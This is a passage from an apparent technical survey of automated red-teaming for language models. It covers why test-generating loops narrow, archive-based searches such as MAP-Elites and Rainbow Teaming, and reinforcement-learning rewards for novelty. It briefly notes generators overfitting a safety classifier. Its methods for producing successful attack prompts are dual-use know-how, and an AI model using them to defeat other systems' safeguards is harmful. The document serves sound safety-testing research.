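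The delay is probably smaller than the gap at update 12 suggests. The three earlier runs, which also trained the target, had figures of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at that update, so 0.891 was unusually high.

To find out whether some prompts had a lasting advantage, Tava matched each new prompt with the most similar one the generator had written for the same request in the previous update. Over updates 2 to 12, prompts whose match had succeeded had a success rate 13 to 14 percentage points higher than the others in all three runs. This made them 1.55 to 1.8 times as likely to succeed, whereas poems were 1.33 times as likely to succeed as tax returns in the model above. The advantage was about the same with a frozen target as it was just after an update to a learning target.

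The takeover is clearest in the prompts' opening words. In the run with the learning target, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of the prompts around updates 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% over the last four updates. Between updates 19 and 24, prompts with that opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. The generator had almost stopped writing the other prompts even though they still worked about half the time, much as the two-kinds model drops tax returns.

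GRPO weights each prompt by comparing its result with its group's average, which partly explains the narrowing. If 60% of a group succeeds, a kind of prompt that succeeds 52% of the time gets an average weight of about $(0.52-0.60)/0.49=-0.16$, so training makes it rarer even though it succeeds more than half the time. Tava recorded average weights between −0.12 and −0.18 for prompts without the common opening over updates 17 to 21.

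These results suggest that the success-only reward was the main cause of the narrowing. Successful prompts were less varied than the full set from the first update on, the reward gave them more weight, and nothing in it favoured prompts that differed from the others. The other possible explanations either failed their checks or explained only the timing of the fall in variety or part of its size.

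The earlier work by Bullwinkel and colleagues supports this. Their reward had several parts, including one for the target's answer and one for whether the prompt was coherent and kept to the request, but none for variety. Adding a bonus for entropy, meaning less predictable word choice, improved Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.30 and raised the mean embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34, but lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. When they read the prompts, they found that the wording varied more but the underlying approach stayed much the same. They concluded that the reward would need to measure differences in strategy, an idea behind the novelty rewards covered in a later section.

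The evidence is circumstantial, mainly because Tava never changed the reward. Each new set-up also had only one run, and chance made a large difference early on. The runs with the learning target and the frozen target had identical settings for their first two updates, yet their diversity retention after the second was 0.915 and 1.074 respectively. The frozen run also had two very large early updates, which may have made it start narrowing sooner.

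A single classifier judged every prompt, so the advantage of successful prompts could come from the classifier's preferences, a weakness in the target, or the prompts themselves. One embedding model measured all the distances, and a count of shared three-word sequences showed no comparable loss of diversity. The study didn't measure whether an update made particular successful prompts more likely. In an indirect check on the earlier runs, a family's success in one update barely correlated with its growth in the next (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01).

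A direct test would add a diversity term to the reward and change nothing else. If diversity rose while success stayed level, that would be much stronger evidence. Several runs of each version, a second scorer and a second embedding model would address most of the other gaps.

### Copying without training

A loop can narrow even if the generator's weights don't change. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gave a small language model a few example prompts and asked it for new ones that would make an image generator produce unsafe pictures. A new prompt replaced the lowest-scoring example if it scored higher. The model wrote 1,000 prompts in each run.

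Against one version of Stable Diffusion with a medium safety setting, 90.8% of the generator's prompts succeeded, but only 30.8% were unique. Perez and colleagues' method, which draws its examples from a pool generated in one pass, had a 23.9% success rate, and 98.7% of its prompts were unique. Mehrabi and colleagues explain that the generator finds an effective prompt and then keeps repeating it or something close to it. The share of unique prompts excludes only exact repeats, so the real variety was probably lower.

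They also tried a rule that replaces only the newest example and keeps the others, which people had written. On the same target, the success rate was 49.8% and 96.8% of the prompts were unique. The permanent examples work like the evenly split fifth in the two-kinds model, because they stay in place whatever the scores are.

The choice of generator affected prompt diversity as much as the replacement rule did. With weakest-example replacement and a weaker safety setting, only 3.9% of BLOOM's prompts were unique, compared with 90.5% of Falcon's, though both generators succeeded more than 85% of the time.

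Scores aren't necessary for this kind of narrowing either. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked language models to alter a short program, then alter the result, and so on in chains of 300 steps. They kept every valid version, without selecting for quality. In 87% of the 150 chains in their main experiment, more than 93% of the steps returned to a program structure that the chain had already visited. A typical chain visited about 10 structures, compared with about 143 for a conventional method that replaces random parts of the program.

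Asking for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures, compared with 1.7 for "a small mutation". The experiment used a tiny programming language, and each step used only the latest program, so the figures may not carry over to test prompts. The two-kinds model would predict no narrowing here, since every version counts as equally successful. Repeated rewriting evidently tends towards familiar forms even without selection by score, so a loop that rewrites its best prompts has this tendency in addition to any effect of the scores.

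Showing the generator its past tests can also make its new tests more varied. *SIRAJ* (2025) describes a system that writes tests for AI agents. When its generator could see the tests it had already written, the average number of different sequences of tool calls in the tests rose from 18.3 to 28.4. A generator can use earlier tests as a record of what it has already covered, as well as examples to imitate.

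Copying and training need different remedies. If the narrowing comes from the examples, a tester can replace them, reword the instruction or start again with none, because the generator's weights haven't changed. Narrowing that comes from training is in the weights and affects every prompt the generator writes. In Tava's follow-up, prompts for different requests also became more alike, and their average distance fell from 0.232 to 0.136 in the run with the learning target. To tell which kind of narrowing a loop has, a tester can run the generator with an empty archive and compare the spread of its prompts with that of the original model's prompts. If a loop involves both copying and training, fresh examples alone may not be enough.

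### When concentration is the right choice

Narrowing is a fault only if the tester wants to find a wide range of failures. A tester who wants to confirm a failure needs many tests close to it, and one who wants to find a serious failure quickly on a small budget has good reason to follow the first signs of one. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop from Microsoft Research that narrows on purpose.

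CART first tests each of 12 risk categories once. After that, it usually picks categories by Thompson sampling, a bandit method that draws a random success rate for each category from the range its results make plausible, then tests the category with the highest draw. In the earlier example, with 6 failures in 20 tests on poems and 1 in 4 on business plans, the draws for both would centre on about a third. The draws for business plans would vary almost twice as much, so business plans would still get plenty of tests, as under UCB1.

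The choice of category is separate from the choice of wording. The generator has to change the setting, the user's role, the language or some other feature of each new test, and record what it changed. Zhang and colleagues argue that a failure that recurs across such changes is better evidence than the same failure on one template, and this is the strongest part of the case for concentration. For example, ten varied prompts on flattery about poems can show that the problem is real and not just triggered by one sentence.

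In three sets of tests, CART found failures at a higher rate than replayed benchmark prompts did on every target. On the tests of agents, the replayed prompts found almost none. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of concentrating on particular categories, because CART also rewrote its prompts and the benchmark prompts stayed fixed. A version of CART that rewrote prompts but chose categories at random would have shown how much the concentration added.

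In the two-kinds model, concentrating on the kind with the higher success rate helps more when the two rates are further apart. With success rates of 40% and 30%, concentration raises the failure rate from 35% to at most 40%, but the second kind is lost. With rates of 40% and 4%, it raises the failure rate from 22% to 40%, so a tester who wants as many failures as possible has much more reason to accept that loss. A loop that simply follows its successes narrows in both cases, whether or not the tester has decided that the gain is worth the loss.

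Which failures are easiest to find also depends on the generator. With the same target and starting cases, CART's average failure rate across seven scorers was 57.8% when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and 12.7% when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did. A loop can therefore concentrate on the failures its generator is good at provoking and miss other weaknesses in the target.

Finding the worst failure is a weaker reason to narrow, because the easiest failure to find may not be the worst. CART's scorer rates the severity of each failure, but the Thompson sampling step counts only how many failures each category has produced. In one set of tests, Grok 4.3 failed more often than Kimi K2.6, but Kimi had the higher average risk score. To find the worst failure, a loop would need to use severity when choosing what to test next, and still run some tests outside the categories it tests most, in case the worst failure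 rarely appears.

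## Does an archive of past tests keep the search wide?

In a loop that builds each round from its most successful prompts, every prompt competes with every other, so a kind of prompt with a small advantage takes up a larger share of each new round. An archive can limit that competition by sorting prompts into cells, for example by topic, and letting each prompt compete only with others in its cell. Prompts about poems then can't push out prompts about tax returns, however often the poem prompts succeed.

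This is the idea behind quality-diversity search, a family of methods from evolutionary computing that look for many solutions that are each good but differ from one another. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced a simple and widely used version, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). An ordinary optimiser returns one best solution, while MAP-Elites returns the best it has found for each combination of features the user cares about. Before language models, engineers used it on problems such as designing the body shapes of walking soft robots.

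The tester chooses the features first. For flattery, they might be the work that the user shares (ten kinds) and the user's mood (five kinds), which makes a grid of 50 cells. The program then runs this loop:

```
archive = empty grid
put some starting prompts into their cells
repeat:
    parent = random prompt from the archive
    child  = generator rewrites parent
    cell   = features(child)              # e.g. (tax return, proud)
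    score  = scorer(target(child))
    if archive[cell] is empty or score > score of the prompt there:
        archive[cell] = child
```

Suppose the cell for nervous poets holds a prompt that scored 9 for flattery. The generator rewrites it as a prompt about a proud user's tax return, which scores only 3. A loop that kept only the highest-scoring prompts would drop this one, but MAP-Elites stores it because its cell is empty. Later the generator may rewrite it as a prompt about a nervous user's tax return, which scores 8. Researchers call such intermediate prompts stepping stones.

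Every filled cell is equally likely to supply the next parent, so succeeding more often doesn't make poems more likely to be chosen as parents. This removes the compounding in the previous section's two-kinds model. But if most of the generator's rewrites drift back to poems, most of the tests will still be about poems, even though the archive stores only a few of those tests.

### Rainbow Teaming

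Rainbow Teaming, the 2024 method that Samvelyan and colleagues built on MAP-Elites, deals with this drift by choosing the cell before the generator writes anything. The program draws a parent from the archive and, separately, a cell to aim for. The generator then rewrites the parent once for each feature, for example first to change the subject and then the mood. The program also aims more often at cells whose current prompt is weak, with probability

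$$p(z)\propto e^{-F(z)/T}$$

where $F(z)$ is the score of the prompt in cell $z$ and $T$ is 0.1. (The paper's pseudocode omits the minus sign, but its text describes a bias towards weak cells.) Perez and colleagues used the same formula with the opposite sign to pick examples, which sent their generator back to whatever had already worked.

A judge model compares the target's answers to the old and new prompts several times, with the order swapped. The new prompt replaces the old one if its answer is judged worse in most of the comparisons. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores partly because a score has a maximum. Once a prompt reaches the maximum, no later prompt can beat it, and the cell stops improving.

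They tested this with a version that used a safety classifier's score instead of the judge. The archive soon almost stopped changing. Its prompts did better on that classifier than those from the version with the judge, but worse when GPT-4 graded the answers, which suggests that the search had partly adapted to the classifier.

The clearest example of the method uses harmless trivia questions. The target was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the grid had three features: ten topics, four question words (who, what, when and where) and ten length ranges between 24 and 96 characters. These make 400 cells, although the paper's settings table lists an archive size of 100.

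The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered every question too. If the judge found the question factual and the larger model's answer better, the question scored 1. A question that didn't pass could still go into an empty cell with a score of 0.1, since it might lead to better questions later. The search started from 256 existing trivia questions and ran for 1,000 rounds. The table adds two measures to the coverage figures given earlier for this loop and for a baseline without past questions.

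| Measure | Rewriting past questions | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of filled cells | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Average score | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The gap in filled cells understates the difference between the archive loop and the baseline. Each stored question scores either 1 or 0.1, so the archive loop's average of 0.91 means that the target failed on about 90% of its stored questions. The baseline's average of 0.79 means that the target failed on about 77%. If those averages cover only filled cells, the archive loop found a failure in about 87% of the grid and the baseline in about 69%.

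The baseline left most of its gaps among the shortest questions. One likely reason is that shortening an existing question is easier for a generator than writing a very short one on a set topic. The rewritten questions also shared less wording with each other than the ones written from scratch. In the experiments of Gurkan and colleagues, repeated rewriting led back to familiar forms, but the model there could change anything. Here the program picks the direction in which each rewrite has to change the prompt.

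### A full grid can hold near copies

A small change of wording can often move a prompt to a new cell. The similarity filter described in the section on coverage guards against this by discarding about 24% of rewrites. Without the filter, more of the safety prompts succeeded, but they shared much more wording. Repetitive text also compresses better, and a file-compression program shrank the unfiltered archive to about a sixth of its size, compared with about a third for the filtered one.

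The unfiltered result is still useful for testing whether one approach works everywhere, but it is poor evidence of a hundred different failures. Even with the filter, two cells can end up with similar prompts that came from different parents, because the filter compares a prompt only with its parent.

An archive also becomes out of date once developers train on it. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the loop 15 times against the small Llama 2 model, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the archives, and tested it on the 300 prompts in the other three. Training cut the success rate of those 300 prompts from 92% to 0.3%. When the researchers ran the loop again on the trained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. The 300 prompts came from separate runs but shared a grid and generator with the training prompts, so they made the model look much safer than a fresh search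 did. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), reports that Rainbow Teaming has been part of the safety work on Meta's Llama 3 models.

### Several tests per cell

An archive with 100 cells and one prompt per cell can hold at most 100 tests. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead keeps every prompt whose score exceeds 0.6. A judge model scores each answer separately, using its estimated probability that the answer is unsafe. This avoids comparing every new prompt with every stored one, which would take more and more model calls as the cells fill up.

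After 1,000 rounds against an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, the archive held about 10,400 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. The storage rule explains much of that gap. For a fairer comparison, Dang and colleagues also took only the highest-scoring prompt from each cell. On one set of starting prompts, 95.6% of these succeeded, against 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming. But the comparison used a 3-billion-parameter generator. The original Rainbow Teaming study used one with 70 billion parameters, and 98% of its prompts succeeded against an earlier Mistral model, so the method may need a stronger generator.

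Computing self-BLEU on the full archive would have taken too much computation, so the team measured it on one prompt per cell, where the two methods scored about the same. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the extra prompts are varied, since the roughly 100 prompts in each cell could all be rewordings of a single idea.

Storing many prompts per cell can also bring back the narrowing that the grid was meant to prevent. If the cell for nervous poets holds 300 prompts and the one for proud taxpayers holds 30, a program that picks parents evenly from all stored prompts will pick from the poets' cell ten times as often. Picking a cell first and then a prompt within it avoids this.

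### What a fixed grid leaves out

The main objection to these methods is that the grid contains only what its designers thought of. This hardly matters in one example from Samvelyan's thesis, a quality-diversity search for weaknesses in a program that plays simulated football. The grid's 160 cells stand for positions of the ball on the pitch, and the ball can't be anywhere else in play, so the grid is complete for that feature. Nobody has a comparable grid of everything that people might say to an assistant.

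In the flattery grid, for example, the features are the user's work and mood, and each test is a single message. Yao and colleagues found that models that have had later training will drop an answer when the user objects. All 50 cells could be full without any test of that behaviour. The tester can add a feature for it, but each feature multiplies the number of cells. Two more features with ten values each would turn 50 cells into 5,000.

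A grid can misrepresent how much a search has found, even within the features it covers. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ran MAP-Elites on a grid of 625 cells, using two features that describe how a request is worded. They compared it with several other methods, allowing each 15,000 queries. Of the other methods, the one with the highest coverage was a loop that repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's replies and has no archive. A cell counts as a failure if its score is above 0.5.

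| Target | Filled cells, with archive | Filled cells, without | Failing cells, with archive | Failing cells, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.0% | 61.4% | 370 | 291 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3% | 63.2% | 146 | 73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72.3% | 58.6% | 0 | 0 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, the archive filled far fewer cells, but twice as many contained failures. On GPT-5-Mini, it filled more cells than on any other target, and none contained failures. The share of filled cells therefore mostly measures how easily the generator moves around the grid.

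The count of failing cells doesn't show how many categories of harm the failures cover. Munshi and colleagues score each answer on ten categories and keep the highest score, but the grid has no feature for the category. The map for Llama 3 would look the same whether its 370 failing cells covered all ten categories or only one. The placement of prompts is also uncertain. A language model rates each prompt from 0 to 1 on both features, and each cell is only 0.04 wide, so a small rating error can put a prompt in a neighbouring cell.

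Other systems still use grids that their designers fix in advance. *T-MAP* (2026) searches a two-feature grid for failures in agents that use tools, and *DéjàQ* (2026) uses a grid of categories to evolve practice problems for training a model.

### Automated Capability Discovery

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) removes the grid. The generator invents whole kinds of task, and those that pass a novelty check enter the archive. The archive keeps successes as well as failures because the aim is to map what a model can and can't do.

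In each round, the generator gets a sample of the tasks already in the archive and proposes a new one. It writes the instructions, two versions of the task, and a Python program that scores the answers. For work that a program can't check, such as a short story, the scoring program calls a judge based on GPT-4o. After the generator gets the target's results, it can revise the task up to five times to correct errors and adjust the difficulty.

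For the novelty check, an embedding model finds the five tasks in the archive most similar to the proposed one. GPT-4o compares the proposed task with them and decides whether it is "interestingly new", considering the subject, the difficulty, the skill involved and whether the target succeeded. The target attempts each task five times and needs to succeed at least three times.

With GPT-4o as both generator and target, 5,000 proposals led to 1,330 tasks that passed the check. A clustering program sorted them into 25 groups, including logic puzzles, music, legal texts and recipes. The run cost about $450, which is 9 cents per proposal or 34 cents per task kept. At the end, about 20% of proposals still passed as new, so the search hadn't run out of new tasks.

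The 20% is hard to interpret beyond that, because it depends on how strict GPT-4o is. It also isn't an estimate of how much the archive is missing, since the generator wrote each proposal after reading earlier ones.

Lu and colleagues asked people recruited online to check the tasks and the scores. They judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with the human scores, with an F1 of 0.86, but they passed wrong answers more often than they failed right ones. Agreement was lowest on the tasks rated very difficult. The human scores also showed the target succeeding much less often as tasks got harder, whereas its automatic success rate hardly changed. The archive probably misses failures on the hardest tasks, where a tester would most expect them.

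The archive covers many kinds of task, but the failures are concentrated in a few of them. Going by the published success rates for the 25 groups, GPT-4o failed 143 of the 1,330 tasks, or 11%. More than half of those failures are in four groups: puzzles, spatial problems, advanced maths, and a mix of creative and logical tasks. In the groups for legal work and recipes, the success rate was 100%. That may be partly because the scorer is lenient, since GPT-4o can grade its own answers on open-ended tasks.

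A novel result isn't necessarily worth a tester's attention either. People who reviewed the tasks for the team found about 37% of them surprising. The model didn't reliably predict which tasks people would find surprising, so the team chose its published examples by hand.

### Can a novelty check find what the generator never writes?

A novelty check can only reject proposals, so it can't add a kind of task that the generator never proposes. Lu and colleagues ran their loop with two other pairings of models, which lets us see how much the generator matters.

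| Generator | Target | Tasks kept out of 5,000 | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

Replacing the target with a much weaker model barely changed the number of tasks or their broad categories. Replacing the generator more than doubled the number of tasks and changed their character, even though GPT-4o did the novelty check in all three runs. The archive therefore seems to depend more on what the generator tends to write than on what the target can do.

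Claude's archive is larger than GPT-4o's, but not simply wider. Nine of its 46 groups have "quantum" in their names, and these hold 633 tasks, or 22% of its total. Those tasks were different enough from one another to pass the check, but they share a theme that few real users would bring up. None of the 46 groups is named for law, cooking or humour, whereas GPT-4o's tasks formed a group for each. Claude's broader groups may include some tasks on these topics, since a map of the embeddings shows its tasks spread across most of GPT-4o's area.

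Repeating the search with the same generator doesn't solve this. Three shorter runs with GPT-4o, each from a different random start, produced similar spreads of tasks. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a stable "capability signature" of the target. A generator with stable tendencies would explain it equally well, and the runs with other models favour that explanation. They recommend using several generators, which should help where the generators differ. It would not have helped with Bloom's political-bias scenarios, where all four generators neglected cultural questions.

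The objection is therefore right about both kinds of archive, but they miss different things, so a tester can use one to check the other. A search without a grid can turn up categories that the designers missed, and these can become the cells of a fixed grid for testing other models. Lu and colleagues did a simple version of this when they gave Llama 3 8B the 1,330 tasks that GPT-4o had written for itself. Llama did much worse than GPT-4o on tasks that take several steps, but the gap was smaller on imaginative writing. People or logs of real conversations would still have to supply the categories that no generator proposes.

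A more recent system shows another way a filter can limit a search. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), from Sakana AI, extends Lu and colleagues' method to a changing population of models. The program checks how often the current models solve a task, then prompts the generator for a harder, an easier or a new variant. A judge model compares each proposal with the three most similar tasks in the full archive, and the generator tries to solve its own task to catch mistakes.

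The program also removes any task that none of the models can solve and restores its parent. That makes sense for Dai and colleagues, who want tasks that distinguish between models and help breed better ones. A tester who copied the rule would lose the failures that all the models share, along with the broken tasks. Having people check a sample of the unsolved tasks would be slower but keep those failures.

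### Cells that form during the search

A program can also group prompts by similarity as the search runs, so that nobody has to define the cells in advance. Evolutionary researchers call these groups niches or species. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) notes that such niches are uneven and vary from run to run, whereas MAP-Elites keeps its boundaries fixed. The variation is a drawback when comparing two models, because the tester needs the same cells for both.

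In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested whether such groups at least keep the prompts varied. Each version of the method had ten runs, and each run started with the same 50 prompts and made 2,000 evaluations. The program usually chose parents from within one group, mixed groups when the search stalled, and stopped using groups that no longer improved.

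They measured similarity in two ways, by the distance between embeddings and by a model's judgement of whether each prompt implies the other. They combined each measure with two grouping rules. The first builds a group around its highest-scoring prompt and admits only prompts close to it. The second links neighbours into chains, so a group can contain prompts that have little in common. For example, a poem is close to a song lyric, a song lyric to a wedding speech, and a wedding speech to a sales pitch, so the poem and the pitch could share a group.

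The best prompts became less varied over the search in every version, and neither grouping rule had a consistent advantage. The chaining rule produced slightly higher typical scores, but the difference could be due to chance. More groups didn't reliably mean more varied prompts. Chaining with the implication measure produced a few large groups that mixed unrelated topics, and most of its high-scoring prompts were variants of a few starting ones. Chaining with embeddings kept the groups spread across the starting topics.

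The groups determine which prompts become parents, but several groups can still hold versions of the same idea. The number of groups depends on the similarity measure used to form them, so it can't show whether that measure was a good one. Shelar and Desell therefore used a second embedding model and a record of which starting prompt each later prompt came from to check whether the groups made sense. A tester can keep the same record for any archive with almost no extra work. If most of the cells in a full grid trace back to two or three starting prompts, the search was probably narrower than the grid suggests.

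## Can a generator be trained to keep its tests varied?

An archive controls which past tests a generator rewrites, but it leaves the generator's own tendencies unchanged. Training with reinforcement learning changes those tendencies by adjusting the generator's weights over hundreds or thousands of batches of prompts, using the scorer's grades as rewards. A trained generator needs no archive and no examples in its instructions.

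Perez and colleagues trained a generator this way in 2022, and later methods start from a version of their reward:

$$J_{\text{plain}}=\mathbb E\left[R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid z)}\right]$$

Here $z$ is the instruction that the generator receives, $x$ is the prompt it writes, $y$ is the target's answer and $R(y)$ is the score. $\pi(x\mid z)$ is the probability that the generator writes $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid z)$ is the same probability before training. The second term penalizes the generator for drifting from the original model, which keeps the prompts readable. Nothing in the formula rewards variety, which probably caused the narrowing that Tava found.

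### Rewarding novelty

The natural fix is to put variety into the reward. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed the idea of curiosity from research on agents that learn to explore video games and other environments. Their reward adds three terms:

$$J=J_{\text{plain}}+\mathbb E\left[-\lambda_E\log\pi(x\mid z)+\lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x)+\lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)\right]$$

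The first new term is an entropy bonus, which is large when the generator assigned the prompt a low probability. The other two are novelty rewards, which compare the prompt with a memory of every prompt the generator has written during training. $B_{\text{words}}$ is the negative of the prompt's self-BLEU score against the memory, and $B_{\text{meaning}}$ falls as the prompt's embedding gets closer to those in the memory. The $\lambda$s set the weight of each term.

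The entropy bonus alone can't keep the tests varied because it ignores what the generator wrote in earlier batches. A generator that picks at random among four flattery prompts gets the same bonus in the thousandth batch as in the first. With a novelty reward, each of the four prompts earns less once it is stored in the memory of past prompts, so the generator gets more reward for writing a fifth.

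Hong and colleagues used a very small generator, a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, and a classifier that scored the target's answers for toxicity. They ran each method three times. In the first task, the generator added a few words to the start of a film review, and the target, also GPT-2, continued the text. The curiosity reward produced about as many failures as the plain reward, but the failures were clearly more varied in wording and meaning. With targets trained to follow instructions, the curiosity reward also produced more failures than the other methods.

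The ablations tested simpler ways to get variety. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model made the prompts more varied but less effective, and no setting matched the curiosity reward on both counts. Sampling the generator's words more randomly helped, but far less than novelty rewards did. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised the distance between embeddings but did not make the wording more varied. Hong and colleagues also tried rewarding variety in the target's answers, but the generator still tended to stay with prompts it had already found. These comparisons favour the curiosity reward somewhat, because the team measured variety by word overlap and embedding distance, which the novelty terms also use.

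They then tried the method on LLaMA2-7b-chat, whose developers had reported no toxic answers on a fixed test set. The generator found 196 prompts whose answers the classifier marked as toxic. This is the paper's best argument for using loops instead of fixed test sets, but the published examples weaken it. In one, the target answers a harmless question by telling the user that they can't become a doctor because they are a language model. The reply is wrong and a little rude, and the classifier gave it a 94% probability of being toxic.

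### Treating success as a threshold

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that the curiosity reward still pushes too hard for high scores. A classifier's 0.96 and 0.83 may be equally bad answers, yet a generator that maximises the score will drop the kind of prompt that gets 0.83. They therefore take the score out of the reward and make it a constraint:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[\text{variety and readability terms}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[R(y)\big]\ge d$$

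Training adds $w\,(R(y)-d)$ to the reward and keeps adjusting the weight $w$. If $d$ is 0.7 and the average score is 0.55, the weight rises and the generator looks for failures. Once the average passes 0.7, the weight shrinks and the variety terms have more influence on the reward. The constraint applies to the average score, so a prompt that scores 0.96 helps make up for one that scores 0.4. The difference between their scores stops mattering only when the average is comfortably above the threshold. A second constraint of the same kind uses a classifier that detects gibberish.

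The average score swung above and below the threshold throughout training. Zhao and colleagues think the swings help because each time the generator drifts away from failures, it has a chance to return to them by a different route.

The main comparison used a small GPT-2 model as the generator and a frozen copy of it as the target, with three runs of about 512,000 prompts for each method. The weight on the score in the curiosity reward was lowered so that methods with similar failure rates could be compared. The last three columns cover only the prompts that caused failures, and higher numbers there mean more variety.

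| Method | Failure rate | Variety of wording (1 − self-BLEU) | Mean embedding distance | Vendi Score on embeddings (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, score weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, score weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
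| Curiosity, score weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding novelty rewards, which raised the variety of wording from 0.04 to 0.57 and lowered the failure rate by less than two points. DiveR-CT adds a smaller gain, clearest at the highest failure rate. Variety rises as the failure rate falls, so a tester has to trade one against the other. DiveR-CT makes this trade-off easier to control, because its failure rates were within about three points of the thresholds.

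DiveR-CT also depended less on the training classifier because it did not aim for the highest score. When a second classifier, not used in training, graded the same answers, the failure rate fell much further for the plain reward than for DiveR-CT. The plain reward had partly trained the generator to score well with one classifier.

### Why a novelty signal fades

DiveR-CT also changes the novelty reward. In the curiosity reward, a prompt's novelty depends on its similarity to all the prompts in memory. Zhao and colleagues treat this similarity as an average, although Hong and colleagues' published formula uses a sum. As the memory grows, each new prompt changes the average less.

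Suppose the memory holds 1,000 prompts and the generator writes an unusual one about a tax return, with an average similarity of 0.1 to the rest and so a novelty of −0.1. If the generator repeats this prompt until the memory holds 16 copies, the average similarity rises only to $(1000\times0.1+16\times1)/1016\approx0.114$. The next copy therefore has a novelty of about −0.114, so the generator is rewarded almost as much for repeating an outlier as for writing something new.

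Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. If the memory holds $t$ prompts and the generator nearly repeats its last one, the novelty reward changes by an amount $\Delta$ with

$$\frac{\epsilon-2}{t+1}\ \le\ \Delta\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon}{t+1}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small difference between the two prompts. After 100,000 prompts, a repeat costs the generator at most 0.00002.

Their remedy is to compare each prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the memory. Once the memory holds 16 copies of the tax return prompt, the next copy is compared only with those and earns −1, the lowest possible reward. *RedRFT* (2025) gives a reason to expect this kind of reward to spread the prompts out. A prompt's distance to its nearest neighbours estimates how crowded its part of the embedding space is. The reward is higher in less crowded parts, and its sum over the whole memory measures the entropy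 of the prompts, which is highest when they are spread evenly. The entropy bonus above measures unpredictability in the choice of words, which can be high even when every prompt is in the same part of the space.

The proof is more convincing than the measured benefit. When Zhao and colleagues had DiveR-CT use the whole memory again, wording variety fell from 0.83 to 0.79 and the Vendi Score from 0.123 to 0.117. Both drops were about the size of the differences between runs. Mean embedding distance rose from 0.39 to 0.41 because the older reward favors a higher mean distance.

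### Goals first, then prompts

A generator may vary its prompts more easily if it is given a goal. The OpenAI paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into two stages.

In the first stage, a language model writes a long list of varied goals, each with a scoring rule. To test for flattery, one goal might be to have the target overpraise a business plan, with the rule "Does the reply call the plan sound without mentioning its costs?" The model can invent the goals from a few examples, or turn each entry in an existing dataset into a goal and a rule. The goals must differ from each other, but they don't need to make the target fail at this stage. A judge model later answers the rule's question about each reply, and the score is the probability it gives to "yes".

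In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the generator to turn goals into prompts that work. Each instruction contains a goal and an example prompt. The generator writes a prompt, learns whether it succeeded, and has to write a different one for the same goal, five times in training and ten in testing. The reward is a product:

$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{difference}}\times R_{\text{length}}$$

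$R_{\text{example}}$ applies only to the first attempt and is higher when the prompt stays close to the example, so the generator's first attempts reflect the variety of the original list. $R_{\text{difference}}$ applies to every later attempt and is one minus the prompt's similarity to the closest earlier attempt. $R_{\text{length}}$ penalises long prompts.

Multiplying the success and difference scores, instead of adding them, makes it harder to trade variety for success. Suppose one flattery prompt scores 1.0 for success and 0.1 for difference, and another scores 0.5 on both. Adding ranks the first prompt, a near-repeat, higher (1.1 against 1.0), while multiplying ranks the second higher (0.25 against 0.10). *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a prompt variety rewards only if its own success score passes a threshold, so a generator can't earn them with varied prompts that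 find nothing.

Beutel and colleagues wanted $R_{\text{difference}}$ to depend on how a prompt works and not on its subject, since the list of goals already varies the subjects. They find the directions in the embedding space that distinguish the goals, remove them from each prompt's embedding, and compare what is left. Song and colleagues later measured how much ordinary embeddings need such a correction. They grouped prompts on 50 subjects by subject and by general approach. Changing only the approach lowered the average cosine similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, depending on the embedding model and the list of approaches, while changing only the subject lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. A novelty reward based on raw embeddings therefore mostly rewards new subjects.

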